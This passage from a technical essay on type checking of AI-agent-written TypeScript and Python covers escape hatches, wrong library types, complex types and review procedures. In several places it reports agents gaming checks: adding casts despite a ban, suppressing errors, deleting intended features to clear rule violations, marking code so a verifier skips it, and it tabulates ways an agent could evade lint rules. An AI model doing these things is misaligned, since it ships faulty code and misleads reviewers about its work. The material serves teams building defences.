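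A higher acceptance rate for people's code doesn't prove that it was better, because some people can merge their own changes. *Merged, Not Measured* found that, among performance fixes no one else had approved, 61% of those by people were merged, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of those by agents. About 95% of the fixes that another person had approved were merged, whether a person or an agent had written them.

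None of these figures shows how reviewers respond to `any`. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar pull requests by the same agent, some with new uses of `any` and some without. Copilot had the lowest acceptance rate of the five agents in the type study (33.0%) even though it removed more uses of `any` than it added, but the agents may have worked on very different tasks.

### When suppressing an error is right

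Some code works even though a type checker rejects it. JavaScript converts text to a number before multiplying, so `"8" * 2` gives 16, but TypeScript reports an error. If an old program depends on such conversions, rewriting it to satisfy the checker could break it.

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system that adds types to old JavaScript code without changing what it does. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the types in comments. After each edit, a script produces plain JavaScript from the new version and compares it with the original output. This step removes the types, so any difference means that the agent has changed the program itself. If an agent can't fix an error without changing the program, it adds `@ts-expect-error`. It flags likely bugs for a person to review and gives a neutral explanation for working code that TypeScript can't type.

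Pohle tested the system on two company projects with 81,000 lines and 633 type errors. It finished in 20 minutes for $25, whereas an experienced developer had needed a full working day. Pohle reports that it resolved all 633 errors, but it used 409 suppressions to do so, so many of the errors remain in the code with an explanation attached. Pohle considers 383 of the suppressions necessary and the other 26 avoidable, for example because an agent hid an error everywhere the program used a faulty value instead of correcting the value at its source.

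This still helps the team because they can now see new errors without searching through hundreds of old ones. But the evaluation covered only the first of three planned phases. The later phases would enable stricter checks, which often require changes to the program itself.

Suppressions need maintenance even when people write them. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects that used Pylint, a tool that checks code for errors and poor style. The number in a project tended to keep rising. In the ten projects they examined closely, 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid any warning. They also found 59 cases in which a suppression had hidden warnings that appeared later, with at least 184 such warnings in total. Many of the suppressed warnings concerned naming and style rather than types, but an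 old `# type: ignore` can hide new errors in the same way.

### Vague types that pass the check

An agent can also avoid type errors by choosing types so vague that almost nothing contradicts them. Yee and Guha (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, studied this before coding agents were common. Their tool, TypeWeaver, took JavaScript packages, inserted types that a model had predicted, and ran the TypeScript compiler. They tested three models on 513 packages, without strict checking. Even with the best model, only 21% of packages compiled without errors, so they also counted individual files:

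| Model | Files without errors | Vague annotations in those files | Function types that matched people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 69% | about 40% | 27% |
| DeepTyper | 43% | about 60% | 32% |
| LambdaNet | 25% | about 25% | 42% |

Vague annotations here are `any`, lists of `any`, and `Function`, which accepts any function. The model with the most error-free files matched the human-written types least often, and the model with the fewest matched them most often. InCoder had an advantage in the first column because it annotated only function parameters, which gave it fewer chances to cause an error.

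In one package, LambdaNet typed a parameter as a number, although the program passed text. The compiler should have reported the mismatch, but LambdaNet had also given the function the type `Function`, so the compiler didn't check the arguments.

These models are far weaker than current ones, but newer models can still pass the type check without choosing the right type. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) had newer models annotate 6,000 pieces of Python code. With the better models, mypy found no errors in about 88.6% of cases, but at most 70.5% of the types exactly matched the reference. Some of the types that didn't match may have been equally good, since two different annotations can both be right.

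### A procedure for limiting escape hatches

Telling an agent not to use `any` may not be enough. In a post on NineTwoThree's company blog, *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* (2026), a developer describes giving Claude written instructions that banned `any`. Claude added a cast instead of correcting the types in three files, then quoted the instructions back when asked why. This is a single anecdote. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) has broader evidence, though it covers instructions about logging (code that records what a program does). In pull requests that explicitly asked for logging, agents ignored the request 67% of the time.

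An automated check is more dependable, and a team can set one up as follows:

1. Turn on *lint* rules, which report code that breaks a project's conventions. Strict checking isn't enough, because neither TypeScript's strict option nor mypy's strict mode forbids an `any` that somebody writes deliberately. For TypeScript, the typescript-eslint rules `no-explicit-any`, `no-non-null-assertion` and `ban-ts-comment` cover the most common cases. In mypy, `disallow_any_explicit` reports `Any` written in the code.
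2. Count only what a change adds, since an old project may already contain thousands of escape hatches. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) did this for other code problems by running lint tools on each file before and after an AI-written commit. For approving a pull request, list every new escape hatch. For comparing agents, use the number per 100 added lines. Three in 600 lines is a rate of 0.5, while two in 40 lines is a rate of 5.
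3. Require a reason beside each suppression, and limit it to one line and one kind of error where the language allows. thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter*, a tool aimed at AI-written code, reports suppressions that have no explanation at the top of the file. Its documentation treats "TypeScript error" as a bad reason and "Legacy API returns untyped data, runtime validation applied" as a good one. It checks suppression comments but not `any` or casts, and by default it skips tests.
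4. Remove suppressions that no longer hide anything. In TypeScript, use `@ts-expect-error` instead of `@ts-ignore`. mypy's strict mode already reports unused `# type: ignore` comments.
5. Run all of this where the agent can't change the result, and block the merge if it fails.

Each rule leaves the agent another way to get a clean report:

| Rule | How an agent could get round it | What the team can add |
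|---|---|---|
| No `any` | Cast through `unknown`, use `Function`, or leave a Python function unannotated | Rules against unsafe casts and `Function`, and mypy's strict mode |
| No non-null assertions | Use a cast, or substitute a default such as 0 | Review of new default values |
| No new `any` on changed lines | Define `type Data = any` once, get it approved, and use `Data` everywhere | Rules such as `no-unsafe-member-access`, which use the checker's types to report operations on `any` values |
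| A reason for every suppression | Write a plausible reason that isn't true | Approval by a person who has checked the reason |
| A failed check blocks the merge | Loosen the settings, or move the code to a file that the checker skips | Separate approval for changes to settings and excluded files |

An agent can also satisfy the rules by deleting the code that breaks them. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules, such as printing to the screen from code that shouldn't, in 25 pull requests. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of three models, reviewed and corrected each pull request five times without outside help. In 44 of the 125 runs, the agent eliminated the violation by removing or emptying a file the pull request was supposed to add, or by undoing a renaming that was the purpose of the change.

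Wynter then gave the agent a list of violations from a commercial checker that also warned about deleted files. Fable repaired the code in 93% of runs, compared with 45% without the list, and deleted no features. With the deletion warning turned off, it deleted features in 17 runs. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents couldn't compile code or run tests, although doing so might have discouraged some of the deletions. A team can write its own check that lists the files a pull request deletes or empties, and show the reviewer that list next to the new escape hatches.

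## Reviewing typed code whose types may be wrong

Even when a pull request passes strict checking and adds no `any`, cast or suppression comment, its variables can hold values that contradict their types. The checker compares the types in the code with one another, so it can't verify what a web form, a file or an untyped library will supply when the program runs. TypeScript's rules also allow some contradictions in fully typed code.

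### Two programs that pass the check

This TypeScript program reads an order from a web request and adds 500 cents for shipping:

```typescript
type Order = { id: string; cents: number }

function readOrder(body: string): Order {
  return JSON.parse(body)
}

const order = readOrder('{"id": "A7", "cents": "8000"}')
console.log(order.cents + 500)
```

The compiler reports nothing, even with the strict option on, and the program prints 8000500. The request contained the price as text, so JavaScript joined "8000" and 500 instead of adding them. The compiler misses this because `JSON.parse`, which converts JSON text into a value, returns `any`. Declaring that `readOrder` returns an `Order` gives that value a precise type without checking it. A text search of the pull request won't find the `any`, because the word appears only in TypeScript's own declarations. The typescript-eslint rule `no-unsafe-return`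 would report the line, but it isn't part of strict checking.

The Python version of the mistake involves a special offer. `@dataclass` creates a class with the listed fields, and `**` passes the entries of a dictionary as arguments:

```python
import json
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass
class Offer:
    code: str
    percent: int

def read_offer(body: str) -> Offer:
    return Offer(**json.loads(body))

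offer = read_offer('{"code": "SPRING", "percent": "25"}')
print(offer.percent * 2)
```

mypy's strict mode accepts this program. A shop that wanted to double the discount would expect 50, but the program prints 2525, because Python repeats the text "25". If the `percent` field had been missing, Python would have stopped with an error, since the class requires both arguments. It doesn't compare either argument with its annotation, however. Strict mode would have complained if `read_offer` had returned the result of `json.loads` directly, but building an `Offer` from it avoids that complaint.

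Neither language has a step that would reject the wrong value. *TypeScript's type-independent output* (2016) explains that one of TypeScript's central design goals is for the compiler to produce JavaScript that doesn't depend on the types in the source.

### Gaps in fully typed code

Both programs got their bad values from outside. TypeScript can also produce one from code in which every value has a precise type:

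```typescript
function addShipping(amounts: (number | string)[]): void {
  amounts.push("free")
}

const prices: number[] = [8000, 2500]
addShipping(prices)

let total: number = 0
for (const price of prices) total += price
console.log(total)
```

The program prints "10500free", although `total` is supposed to be a number. `addShipping` takes a list that may contain numbers or text, and TypeScript lets the program pass it a list of numbers. Allowing a list of a narrower type to stand in for a list of a wider one is called *covariance*. It is safe as long as the function only reads the list, but `addShipping` adds text to it, and the caller still treats it as a list of numbers. Java also allows covariance for its arrays, but it checks each write as the program runs and throws an exception if the value has the wrong type.

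TypeScript is also lenient about functions passed to other functions. *Highly Illogical, Kirk* (Hoeflich, Findler and Serrano, 2022) gives the example of a function that adds two numbers. Calling it directly with three arguments is a type error, but a program can pass it to code that will call it with three. TypeScript allows this because of JavaScript's `map`, which calls a function once for each element of a list, passing it the element, its position and the whole list. Most programmers give `map` a function that takes only the element, and a stricter rule would reject all that code.

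The leniency can lead to unexpected results. For example, `["10", "10", "10"].map(parseInt)` passes the type check but returns `[10, NaN, 2]`, because `map` supplies each element's position as the second argument of `parseInt`, which is the number base.

*Understanding TypeScript* (Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen, 2014) explains why TypeScript has such rules. The language is meant to give JavaScript programmers a smooth transition, so it supports established ways of writing JavaScript without major rewriting or annotation, and its type system is deliberately unsound as a result. That was probably a good tradeoff for teams with a lot of JavaScript, because they would have struggled to adopt a checker that rejected much of their working code. The argument is weaker for new code that a model writes, since there is nothing to convert, but that code still has to work with existing libraries.

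### What it costs to enforce types as a program runs

A language can close these gaps by checking values at run time. Typed Racket, a gradually typed version of Racket, inserts checks wherever values flow between typed and untyped code, according to *Are unsound type systems wrong?* (2018). Checking that a value is a number takes very little time. A function is harder to check because its results can't be checked until it runs. The language therefore wraps the function in code that checks each call, so a loop that crosses the boundary a million times runs a million checks.

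Takikawa and colleagues (2016), in *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?*, measured the slowdown in Typed Racket programs as they varied which parts had types. A program with ten parts has 1,024 possible combinations. The vast majority of the partly typed versions ran more than three times slower, and some ran over 100 times slower. Programmers would also find it hard to predict the effect of adding types to one more part, which is a serious problem for a team converting its code gradually.

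Bauman and colleagues (2017) later ran the benchmarks for *Sound gradual typing only mostly dead* with Pycket, an experimental compiler that optimizes a program while it runs. This greatly reduced the overhead, though they acknowledge that performance problems remain. In *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript*, Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues (2015) had already built a sound mode for TypeScript that applies stricter rules before the program runs and adds run-time checks to the JavaScript for whatever those rules can't settle. But Lu, Greenman and colleagues (2023) write in *Gradual Soundness* that gradually typed languages typically have unreliable types, slow boundaries between typed and untyped code, or limits on how the two can interact.

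This overhead is a reason not to expect TypeScript or Python to enforce every annotation, but it doesn't justify skipping validation where data enters a program. Checking an order's two fields once per request takes a few comparisons, which are unlikely to matter next to the time the request spends on the network.

### Library types that don't match the library

Many JavaScript libraries have no types, so TypeScript programmers rely on declarations that others have written. DefinitelyTyped, a public collection that Microsoft maintains, has declarations for about 8,000 packages. Contributors write many of them by hand, and nothing guarantees that a declaration matches the library's code.

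Hoeflich and colleagues built Scotty to find mismatches. It converts a package's declarations into run-time checks, places them between the library and the library's own tests, and runs the tests. In the package `bases`, for example, a test passed the text "2" where the declaration required a number. Typed Racket uses the same basic technique, but the checks' slowness matters much less in Scotty because they run only during testing.

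Scotty could check 2,069 of the 8,006 packages. For most of the others, it couldn't download the source code or run the tests successfully. It found a mismatch in 567 (27%) of the packages it could check. The actual share with errors may be higher or lower, because some mismatches were false alarms and Scotty misses any error that the tests don't trigger.

The researchers investigated some of the mismatches by hand and proposed slightly more than 100 corrections. The maintainers accepted all but two. The paper classifies 100 of the errors:

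| What was wrong in the declaration | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fields of an object | 41 | `checksum` lacked the option for a file's encoding |
| The number of arguments | 27 | `mouse-event-offset` lacked an optional second argument |
| A type that was too narrow | 15 | `natural-compare` accepted only text, but the library also compares numbers |
| Missing values | 9 | `humanize-ms` could return `undefined`, but the declaration didn't allow for it |
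| Other | 8 | `ical` had a declaration for a function that didn't exist |

The examples in the first three rows make the compiler reject correct code. Someone who needs the encoding option of `checksum` gets a type error, and may add a cast to get rid of it. The last two rows are more dangerous because the compiler accepts code that can fail. Type checking often catches calls to functions that a model invented, but it wouldn't have caught a call to the nonexistent function in `ical`.

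A wrong declaration can also lead programmers to set an option that has no effect. The declaration for `envhandlebars` had an option called `arrayEnabled`, but the library read `arraysEnabled`, so code that used the declared name would have passed the type check without setting the real option.

That declaration was one of 30 that had apparently never matched their libraries. Another 47 omitted behavior that was hard to find in the documentation, and 23 became wrong when something else changed. The declaration for `pwd-strength` was accurate for one day, until the library's developers added an option. A pull request that only updates a library can therefore make existing types wrong.

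The proportions are rough because the researchers chose which mismatches to pursue while still building Scotty, and some mismatches were easier to turn into corrections than others.

The two rejected corrections show that some types are left wrong on purpose. In `ffprobe`, a library that reads information about media files, the programmer supplies a function with two parameters, `err` and `info`. Both are declared as always present, but `info` is missing when the call fails and `err` is missing when it succeeds. Correct types would have made programmers check for an error before using `info`, but existing programs without that check would have stopped compiling, so the maintainers kept the wrong types. As a result, the compiler won't warn a reviewer about code that uses `info` without the check.

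In the other case, the declaration for `caseless` left out an internal field so that programmers would use the library's `get` and `set` functions instead. Flint and colleagues say developers' preference for unsound declarations supports the theory that types serve as documentation. The `caseless` decision fits that theory, since the type shows people how to use the library, but the `ffprobe` decision doesn't, because the maintainers were protecting old code.

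### How false types affect readers

The clearest evidence that wrong types harm people comes from Spiza and Hanenberg (2014), in *Type names without static type checking already improve the usability of APIs*. They timed 20 participants programming with an unfamiliar API, with and without type names in its source code, but always without static type checking. Correct names helped, but a single wrong one made people significantly slower than having no type names.

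A wrong type was therefore worse than a missing one, at least in how long people took. The sample was small, and the experiment doesn't show whether wrong types lead to more bugs in the finished code. It also tested programming rather than review. A reviewer who only reads the code may never discover a wrong name that running it could have revealed.

The Python eye-tracking experiment provides an anecdote about reading wrong annotations. The second line of a function called `capitalizeFirstLetter` accidentally had the annotation `list[int]`, a list of whole numbers, instead of `list[str]`, a list of strings. The function still worked. The 27th participant pointed out the mistake, and Alznauer and colleagues say nobody else detected it. They presume it had little effect on their results.

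This can't show how often reviewers miss wrong types, because only about half of the participants would have seen the annotated version, their task was to work out the function's output, and some may have noticed the mistake without mentioning it.

### Whether a clean report makes reviewers careless

People may also review AI-written code less carefully once it has passed a type checker, but the experiments on wrong types don't test this. It is plausible, since programmers adopted more AI-generated JavaScript when it had comments, and a type checker that reports no errors could reassure them in the same way. But reviewers looked longer at passages labeled as AI-written, which might offset the effect. Neither the experiment on comments nor the one on labels varied whether the code had passed a type check.

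Reviewers of typed code can reasonably relax a little, since they don't need to look for misspelled fields that the type checker would have reported. The danger is that they also pay less attention to faults the checker can't detect.

A small drop in reviewers' attention could cancel the benefit of a type checker. Suppose 100 pull requests contain 20 bugs and reviewers find 60% of them. Without a type checker, eight bugs get through. If a checker catches 15% of the bugs, as in the studies of old projects, and the agents fix them, 17 bugs reach review and about seven get through. But if the clean report makes reviewers less careful and they find only 50% of the remaining bugs, 8.5 get through, slightly more than without a checker.

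### A procedure for reviewing typed code

A reviewer can concentrate on the places where types are most likely to be wrong:

1. **Find where outside data enters.** Look for web requests, files, database results, settings and replies from other services. Searching for `JSON.parse` and `.json()` in TypeScript, or `json.loads` in Python, finds many of them. If the changed code uses data that entered elsewhere, check that place too.
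2. **Require validation before the data gets a specific type.** The program should test the actual values and stop with a clear error if they are wrong.
3. **Try to get bad data past the validation.** Send text in place of a number, a null value and an object with a field missing. The program should reject each one where it enters, before any other code uses it.
4. **Compare library types with real results.** When a pull request adds or updates a library, run a test that calls it, including a call that fails. For `ffprobe`, a failed call would have shown that `info` can be missing.
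5. **Look for functions that change a list they receive.** If a function only needs to read the list, declare the parameter `readonly`, and TypeScript will reject any attempt to add to it. The TypeScript option `noUncheckedIndexedAccess`, which strict checking doesn't include, also makes the programmer allow for a missing element when reading from a list by position.
6. **Test what the types don't express.** This includes units, allowed ranges and how one value should relate to another.

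For the second step, TypeScript has a type called `unknown`, which allows almost no operations on a value until the program has tested it. Here is `readOrder` with validation:

```typescript
function readOrder(body: string): Order {
  const data: unknown = JSON.parse(body)
  if (typeof data !== "object" || data === null ||
      !("id" in data) || typeof data.id !== "string" ||
      !("cents" in data) || typeof data.cents !== "number") {
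    throw new Error("Invalid order")
  }
  return { id: data.id, cents: data.cents }
}
```

The program now stops when `cents` arrives as text. Because the parsed value is declared as `unknown`, the compiler rejects the last line of the function if somebody deletes the check that `cents` is a number. In Python, declaring the parsed value as `object` has a similar effect.

Writing these tests by hand is tedious for larger data, but libraries such as Zod for TypeScript and Pydantic for Python can run them from a description of the expected fields. A reviewer should know how the library treats values that are nearly right. By default, Pydantic converts the text "25" to the number 25, which would have fixed the special offer but might hide a fault in the system that sent the text.

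Validation code can be wrong too. TypeScript lets programmers write a function with the result type `data is Order`, which tells the compiler to treat a value as an `Order` whenever the function returns true. The compiler doesn't check that the function tests the right things, so it accepts one that always returns true. If an agent wrote the validation, a reviewer can check it more reliably by sending it bad data than by reading its types.

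The new `readOrder` would still accept a price of minus 8000 cents, since that is a number. The team has to decide which prices are valid and test for them. It should work out the expected results from the requirements, because results copied from the program's output will include any mistakes the program makes.

Some tests that look sensible can miss a fault. The faulty version of `discounted` that returned the discount instead of the price would pass a test that the result lies between zero and the original price, because 2000 is between 0 and 8000. It would fail a test that a 0% discount leaves the price at 8000, because it returns 0.

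## Keeping the types themselves readable

A type can be correct but too complicated to review. TypeScript's types can test conditions, apply a rule to every field of an object and refer to themselves, so some types are small programs. Programmers call writing them *type-level programming*. A reviewer has to work through such a type to know what the compiler will accept. Agents use a wider range of these features than people do, but there is little evidence on whether that makes their code harder to read.

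### A type evaluated by hand

A *generic type* leaves part of itself open. `Map<string, Customer>`, from the discount example, is a generic `Map` filled in with text keys and customer values. Programmers often write the open part as a letter, so `T[]` means a list of whatever type `T` stands for. A *mapped type* builds a new object type by applying a rule to each field of another. A *conditional type* chooses between two types. A *recursive type* refers to itself, so it can describe objects inside other objects.

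Suppose a shop lets its staff correct an order. An agent might write a type for the corrections that uses all four features:

```typescript
interface Order {
  id: string
  cents: number
  address: { street: string; city: string }
}

type Patch<T> = {
  [K in keyof T as K extends "id" ? never : K]?:
    T[K] extends object ? Patch<T[K]> : T[K]
}
```

Here `keyof T` means the names of the fields in `T`, and `T[K]` means the type of the field called `K`. The question mark before the colon makes each field optional. To find out what `Patch<Order>` allows, a reviewer has to do what the compiler does:

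1. List the fields of `Order`, which are `id`, `cents` and `address`.
2. Test each name against `"id"`. The first one matches, so its name becomes `never`, and TypeScript drops the field.
3. Test whether the type of `cents` is an object. It is a number, so the result is `cents?: number`.
4. Test `address` in the same way. It is an object, so apply `Patch` to it. Both of its fields contain text, so they stay as text and become optional.

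The result is `{ cents?: number; address?: { street?: string; city?: string } }`.

The type has a fault that this input doesn't reveal. If somebody adds `placed: Date` to `Order`, `Patch` treats the date like any other object and makes all its properties optional. The compiler then accepts `{ placed: {} }` as a correction, although an empty object isn't a date. The agent could add a condition for dates, and later one for lists, but each would make the type harder for the next reviewer to understand.

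### Two plainer versions

The simplest alternative is to write the result out:

```typescript
interface OrderPatch {
  cents?: number
  address?: { street?: string; city?: string }
}
```

Anyone who knows TypeScript can read this at a glance, but it is no longer linked to `Order`. If somebody renames `cents` to `priceCents` in `Order`, code that sends `cents` will still compile. A program that copies the correction's fields onto the order would then add a useless `cents` field and leave the price unchanged.

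Google's TypeScript style guide, in the copy kept by Chromium, its open-source browser project, suggests a way to keep the connection. One interface holds the shared fields and another extends it:

```typescript
interface OrderDetails {
  cents: number
  address: { street: string; city: string }
}
interface Order extends OrderDetails { id: string }

type OrderChanges = Partial<OrderDetails>
```

`Partial` is a mapped type that comes with TypeScript and makes every field optional, without changing any objects inside them.

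| Event | `Patch<Order>` | `OrderPatch` | `OrderChanges` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody renames `cents` | The compiler reports the old name | The old name still compiles | The compiler reports the old name |
| Somebody adds a `paid` field to `Order` | Staff can change it at once | Staff can't change it until somebody allows it | The same, unless the field goes in `OrderDetails` |
| A correction contains only a new city | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected, because the street is missing |

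`Patch` isn't the safest in every row. Following `Order` automatically catches the renamed field, but it also lets staff mark an order as paid before anyone has decided to allow it. Whether the last row is an advantage depends on the shop, because sending the whole address is less convenient but prevents a correction that combines the old street with a new city.

The style guide recommends the simplest construct that can express the code, and says that some repetition is often less of a burden in the long run than a complex type. One reason is that some tools don't work well with computed types. For instance, a code editor's search for every use of a field may miss the places where a type selects that field by name.

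### More features per pull request

In their comparison of agents' and people's pull requests, Lee and colleagues also counted how many different advanced type features each pull request used. Agents averaged from 5.50 (Codex) to 6.74 (Claude Code), while people averaged 2.66. This difference is 1.45 standard deviations, much larger than the difference for `any` by the same measure.

The count measures how many different features a pull request uses. One short conditional type adds as much as twenty nested inside each other, so the count doesn't show how complicated any single type is. It also includes casts and non-null assertions, which can make code less safe but are easy to read. The researchers found the features by searching for text patterns, and they acknowledge that this can miss deeply nested generic types, which a reviewer would probably find hardest to read.

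Lee and colleagues write that agents introduce "overly complex type constructs", but they didn't assess whether a simpler type would have worked or ask anyone to read the code. Some features may have been necessary for the task.

As with `any`, pull request length may explain part of the difference for Claude Code but probably not for Codex. Agents probably use a wider variety of type features, and a team has reason to look at the types agents write, but the averages can't show that those types are worse.

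### Experiments on reading types

The experiments on reading tested much simpler types. Hoppe and Hanenberg published one in 2013 that compared generic types in Java, such as `List<Customer>`, with *raw* types, such as `List`, which doesn't specify the type of its elements. Generic types helped people use an undocumented API. They made no detectable difference to how long people took to fix type errors, and they made a set of related generic classes harder to extend.

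*Evidence for the benefits of strong typing, where is it?* (2014), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyzed the data, found that generic types had a significant effect only in combination with other factors, such as the task or the order in which people used the two versions. Individual differences were also large. The benefit for undocumented code fits the earlier experiments, since `List<Customer>` names the class a reader needs to look up. `Patch<T>` doesn't show what it contains, so the result may not apply to it.

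Hanenberg and Mehlhorn (2022), in *Two N-of-1 self-trials on readability differences*, measured how extra text affects the readability of code. They compared Java's *lambda expressions*, with and without parameter types, to anonymous inner classes, an older and wordier way to do the same job. A lambda expression is a short function that a programmer writes at the point where it is used. An N-of-1 trial is a randomized experiment on one person, which the researchers repeated with others. Eight people each read 600 short pieces of code in each of two tasks, for 9,600 observations. One task was to count a function's parameters, and the other was to count how many of them the function used.

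People read lambda expressions without types up to 35% faster. In the first task, according to Shape of Code's *Readability of anonymous inner classes and lambda expressions*, lambda expressions saved about 200 milliseconds without types and 90 with them, so the types added roughly a tenth of a second. The savings varied between people by about as much as the averages. Participants counted parameters, which doesn't require knowing their types, so the experiment measured how much annotations slow readers down but gave the annotations no chance to help. Hanenberg and Mehlhorn don't expect an effect this small to matter much in everyday programming.

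Some indirect evidence suggests that programmers find TypeScript's types difficult. *Dynamic Program Slices Change How Developers Diagnose Gradual Run-Time Type Errors*, a 2025 debugging experiment, screened 60 potential participants who said they had written at least 1,000 lines of TypeScript. Eight couldn't pick out the only valid program from four, and only 11 of the other 52 correctly identified all the type constraints in an example. The screening test didn't compare complicated types with plain ones.

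*The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (2023) says that advanced type systems rarely reach mainstream languages partly because of a lack of user evaluation. *Can Advanced Type Systems Be Usable?* (2020) is one such evaluation, of the blockchain language Obsidian, but Obsidian's types track who owns an object and what state it is in. No experiment seems to have given people the same program with computed types and with plain ones, so advice to avoid types like `Patch` rests on experience and on the work needed to evaluate them.

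### Long error messages

Complicated types can also produce long error messages. The release notes for TypeScript 4.1 describe a function that accepts nine positions, such as `"top-left"`. If a programmer misspells one, the error lists all nine. Naming the parts of a type can help. InfoQ's *Typescript 4.2 Released, Improves Types and Developer Experience* (2021) reports that the 4.2 compiler more often shows the name a programmer gave a type instead of its full definition.

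A short message can also be unhelpful if it reports the last step of the compiler's analysis instead of the cause. *Debugging Trait Errors as Logic Programs* (2023) gives an example from Bevy, a game engine written in Rust. In Rust, a *trait* is a set of operations that a type can provide. The compiler rejected a function because one of its parameters, a `Timer`, lacked a required trait. But the function could have satisfied the failed rule in 34 ways, and the compiler's full analysis covered all of them.

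The researchers proposed a debugger that lets programmers follow this reasoning to the cause of the error. *An Interactive Debugger for Rust Trait Errors* (2025) describes a working tool, Argus, and includes a user study. This research addresses how to explain errors in programs that already have complicated types. No one appears to have tested whether longer messages make errors slower to fix, for a person or an agent.

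### When to write the type of a local variable

Simple types can make code harder to read when they appear on every line. Since version 10, Java has let programmers write `var` instead of a local variable's type, and *Local Variable Type Inference* (Marks, 2018) gives guidelines for using it. The main one is that readers should be able to understand a declaration from the surrounding code, without an editor's help. This suits pull requests, which reviewers often read in a web browser rather than an editor.

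| Local variable | Write the type? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `const total = 0` | No | The value shows that it is a number |
| `const customers = new Map<string, Customer>()` | No | The right-hand side already gives the type |
| `const result = await server.load(id)` | Yes | Neither name says what the server returns |
| `const prices = []` | Yes | Nothing shows what the list will contain |

A better name can sometimes replace the type. Marks suggests changing `List<Customer> x` to `var custList`, or to `customers` if it doesn't matter that the value is a list. He also recommends keeping the declaration close to where the program uses the variable. In one of his examples, a programmer replaces a list with a set, which doesn't keep its items in order. A hundred lines later, the program adds an item that it must process last. An explicit type might have prompted the programmer to look for code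 that relied on the order, but Marks would rather shorten the function.

Inference can also choose a type the programmer didn't intend. In Java, `byte flags = 0` creates a small integer, while `var flags = 0` creates an ordinary `int`. `var list = List.of()` creates a list that can hold any kind of object. A reviewer should check the inferred type when the right-hand side is an empty collection or when the size of a number matters.

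Marks points out that people sometimes write one long expression to avoid naming the types of the intermediate results. An agent can write those types easily, so effort is less of a reason to leave them out, but the reader still has to look past them. Requiring types on function signatures while leaving most local types to inference would keep the annotations that describe how to use a function and remove much of the clutter.

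### When a complicated type is worth it

Some longer types make a program easier to understand because they rule out combinations that should never occur. The previous section described `ffprobe`, whose declaration says that an error and a result are both always present. A more accurate type would list the two possibilities:

```typescript
type ProbeResult =
  | { ok: true; info: MediaInfo }
  | { ok: false; error: Error }
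```

With this type, the compiler rejects code that uses `info` without first checking `ok`. A plainer type with two optional fields would also allow a result with both fields or neither, and every function that received one would have to handle those cases.

Complicated types can also save work for the people who call a function. The TypeScript 4.1 notes describe `makeWatchedObject`, which lets a program respond when a field changes. Its type builds event names from the field names, so the compiler accepts `person.on("firstNameChanged", ...)` and rejects a misspelled name. The compiler also infers that the new value is text. The type is hard to read, but a team can review it once, and callers just write an ordinary function call. Without it, each caller would need to know the valid names and value types.

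TypeScript's *Conditional Types* makes a similar case for a function whose result type depends on its input type. One conditional type can replace a list of separate signatures that would grow quickly as the function handled more types. But TypeScript often can't verify the body of such a function, because it can't resolve the condition until the function is called. The author may then need a cast, which leaves every caller relying on a precise type that the compiler hasn't checked.

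### When to simplify an agent's type

A team should ask an agent for a plainer type in any of these cases:

1. The reviewer can't work out what the type becomes for a real input. The input should include awkward fields, such as a date, a list and a value that may be missing. An editor can display the result, but the reviewer should predict it first.
2. The program uses the type only once or twice. Writing out the result will usually be clearer, unless the type has to change whenever another one does.
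3. Nobody can name a mistake that the type prevents and a plainer one would allow.
4. Code that uses the type needs casts to compile, so the extra precision depends on claims that the compiler hasn't verified.
5. The type is recursive, and real data may be nested much more deeply than the examples. The TypeScript 4.1 notes warn that such types can slow down checking or exceed the compiler's limit, and advise against using one that fails on realistic input.
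6. A common mistake produces an error that doesn't identify the field at fault.

If the type does prevent a particular mistake, the agent can record it in a test:

```typescript
// @ts-expect-error: staff must not change an order's ID
const wrong: Patch<Order> = { id: "B2" }
```

If someone later simplifies `Patch` and it starts to accept the ID, the compiler will report that the comment is no longer needed. The agent should also add a comment above the type showing one input and its result. If the type is still generic, Effective TypeScript's *Generic Tips Part 3* (2021) recommends giving long-lived type parameters meaningful names and naming any expression the type repeats.

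## Deciding what to require and writing the rule

People who want types on agent-written code usually assume that models make errors that types expose, that a checker can find these errors independently of the model using little time or compute, that a model can write the annotations with little extra work for the team, and that readers benefit from them. There is a serious objection to each assumption, and the replies to these objections support requiring types in some parts of a program more than in others.

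### The argument and its objections

Types expose some of the errors models make, but their number is easy to exaggerate. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) cites the finding that 94% of compile errors were type errors, then asks readers to imagine their projects "if 94% of your failures went away". In the study behind that figure, type errors caused only about 19% of failed attempts to write a function from a description.

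Endoh, who found that types made an agent's work more expensive, objects that type errors are among the easiest bugs to find and fix. He argues that an agent making many type errors would probably make about as many logic errors, which are a bigger problem. But he accepts that untyped code may contain type errors on paths the tests never execute. A checker examines those paths too, and would have caught about 15% of the bugs that people committed to older projects.

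The checker runs in seconds and applies the same rules whichever model wrote the code, but the agent usually writes the types as well as the code, and it can use an escape hatch to silence an error. Stronger tools have the same weakness. In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) asked open models to write Scala programs that the verification tool Stainless could prove correct. The models couldn't do this reliably. In one program that did compile, the model had marked functions with `@library`, which makes Stainless skip them. A team can make the check more independent of the agent by having a person approve function signatures before the agent writes the bodies, and by preventing the agent from changing the checker's settings.

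Writing annotations is cheap. Pohle had agents work through 633 type errors for $25. But somebody still has to review the types. If a 50,000-line project has 2,500 functions and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each signature, the review takes about 14 hours, or $830 at $60 an hour. The team can spend less by starting with the functions that other modules use.

The claim that types help readers has the weakest support, since neither eye-tracking experiment found that annotations improved understanding. Types did help people navigate unfamiliar classes, which supports requiring annotations on function signatures but not on every local variable.

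### The case for dynamic languages

Supporters of dynamic languages say that models know these languages better, the code is shorter, people wait less for results, and tests catch the same faults as type checkers.

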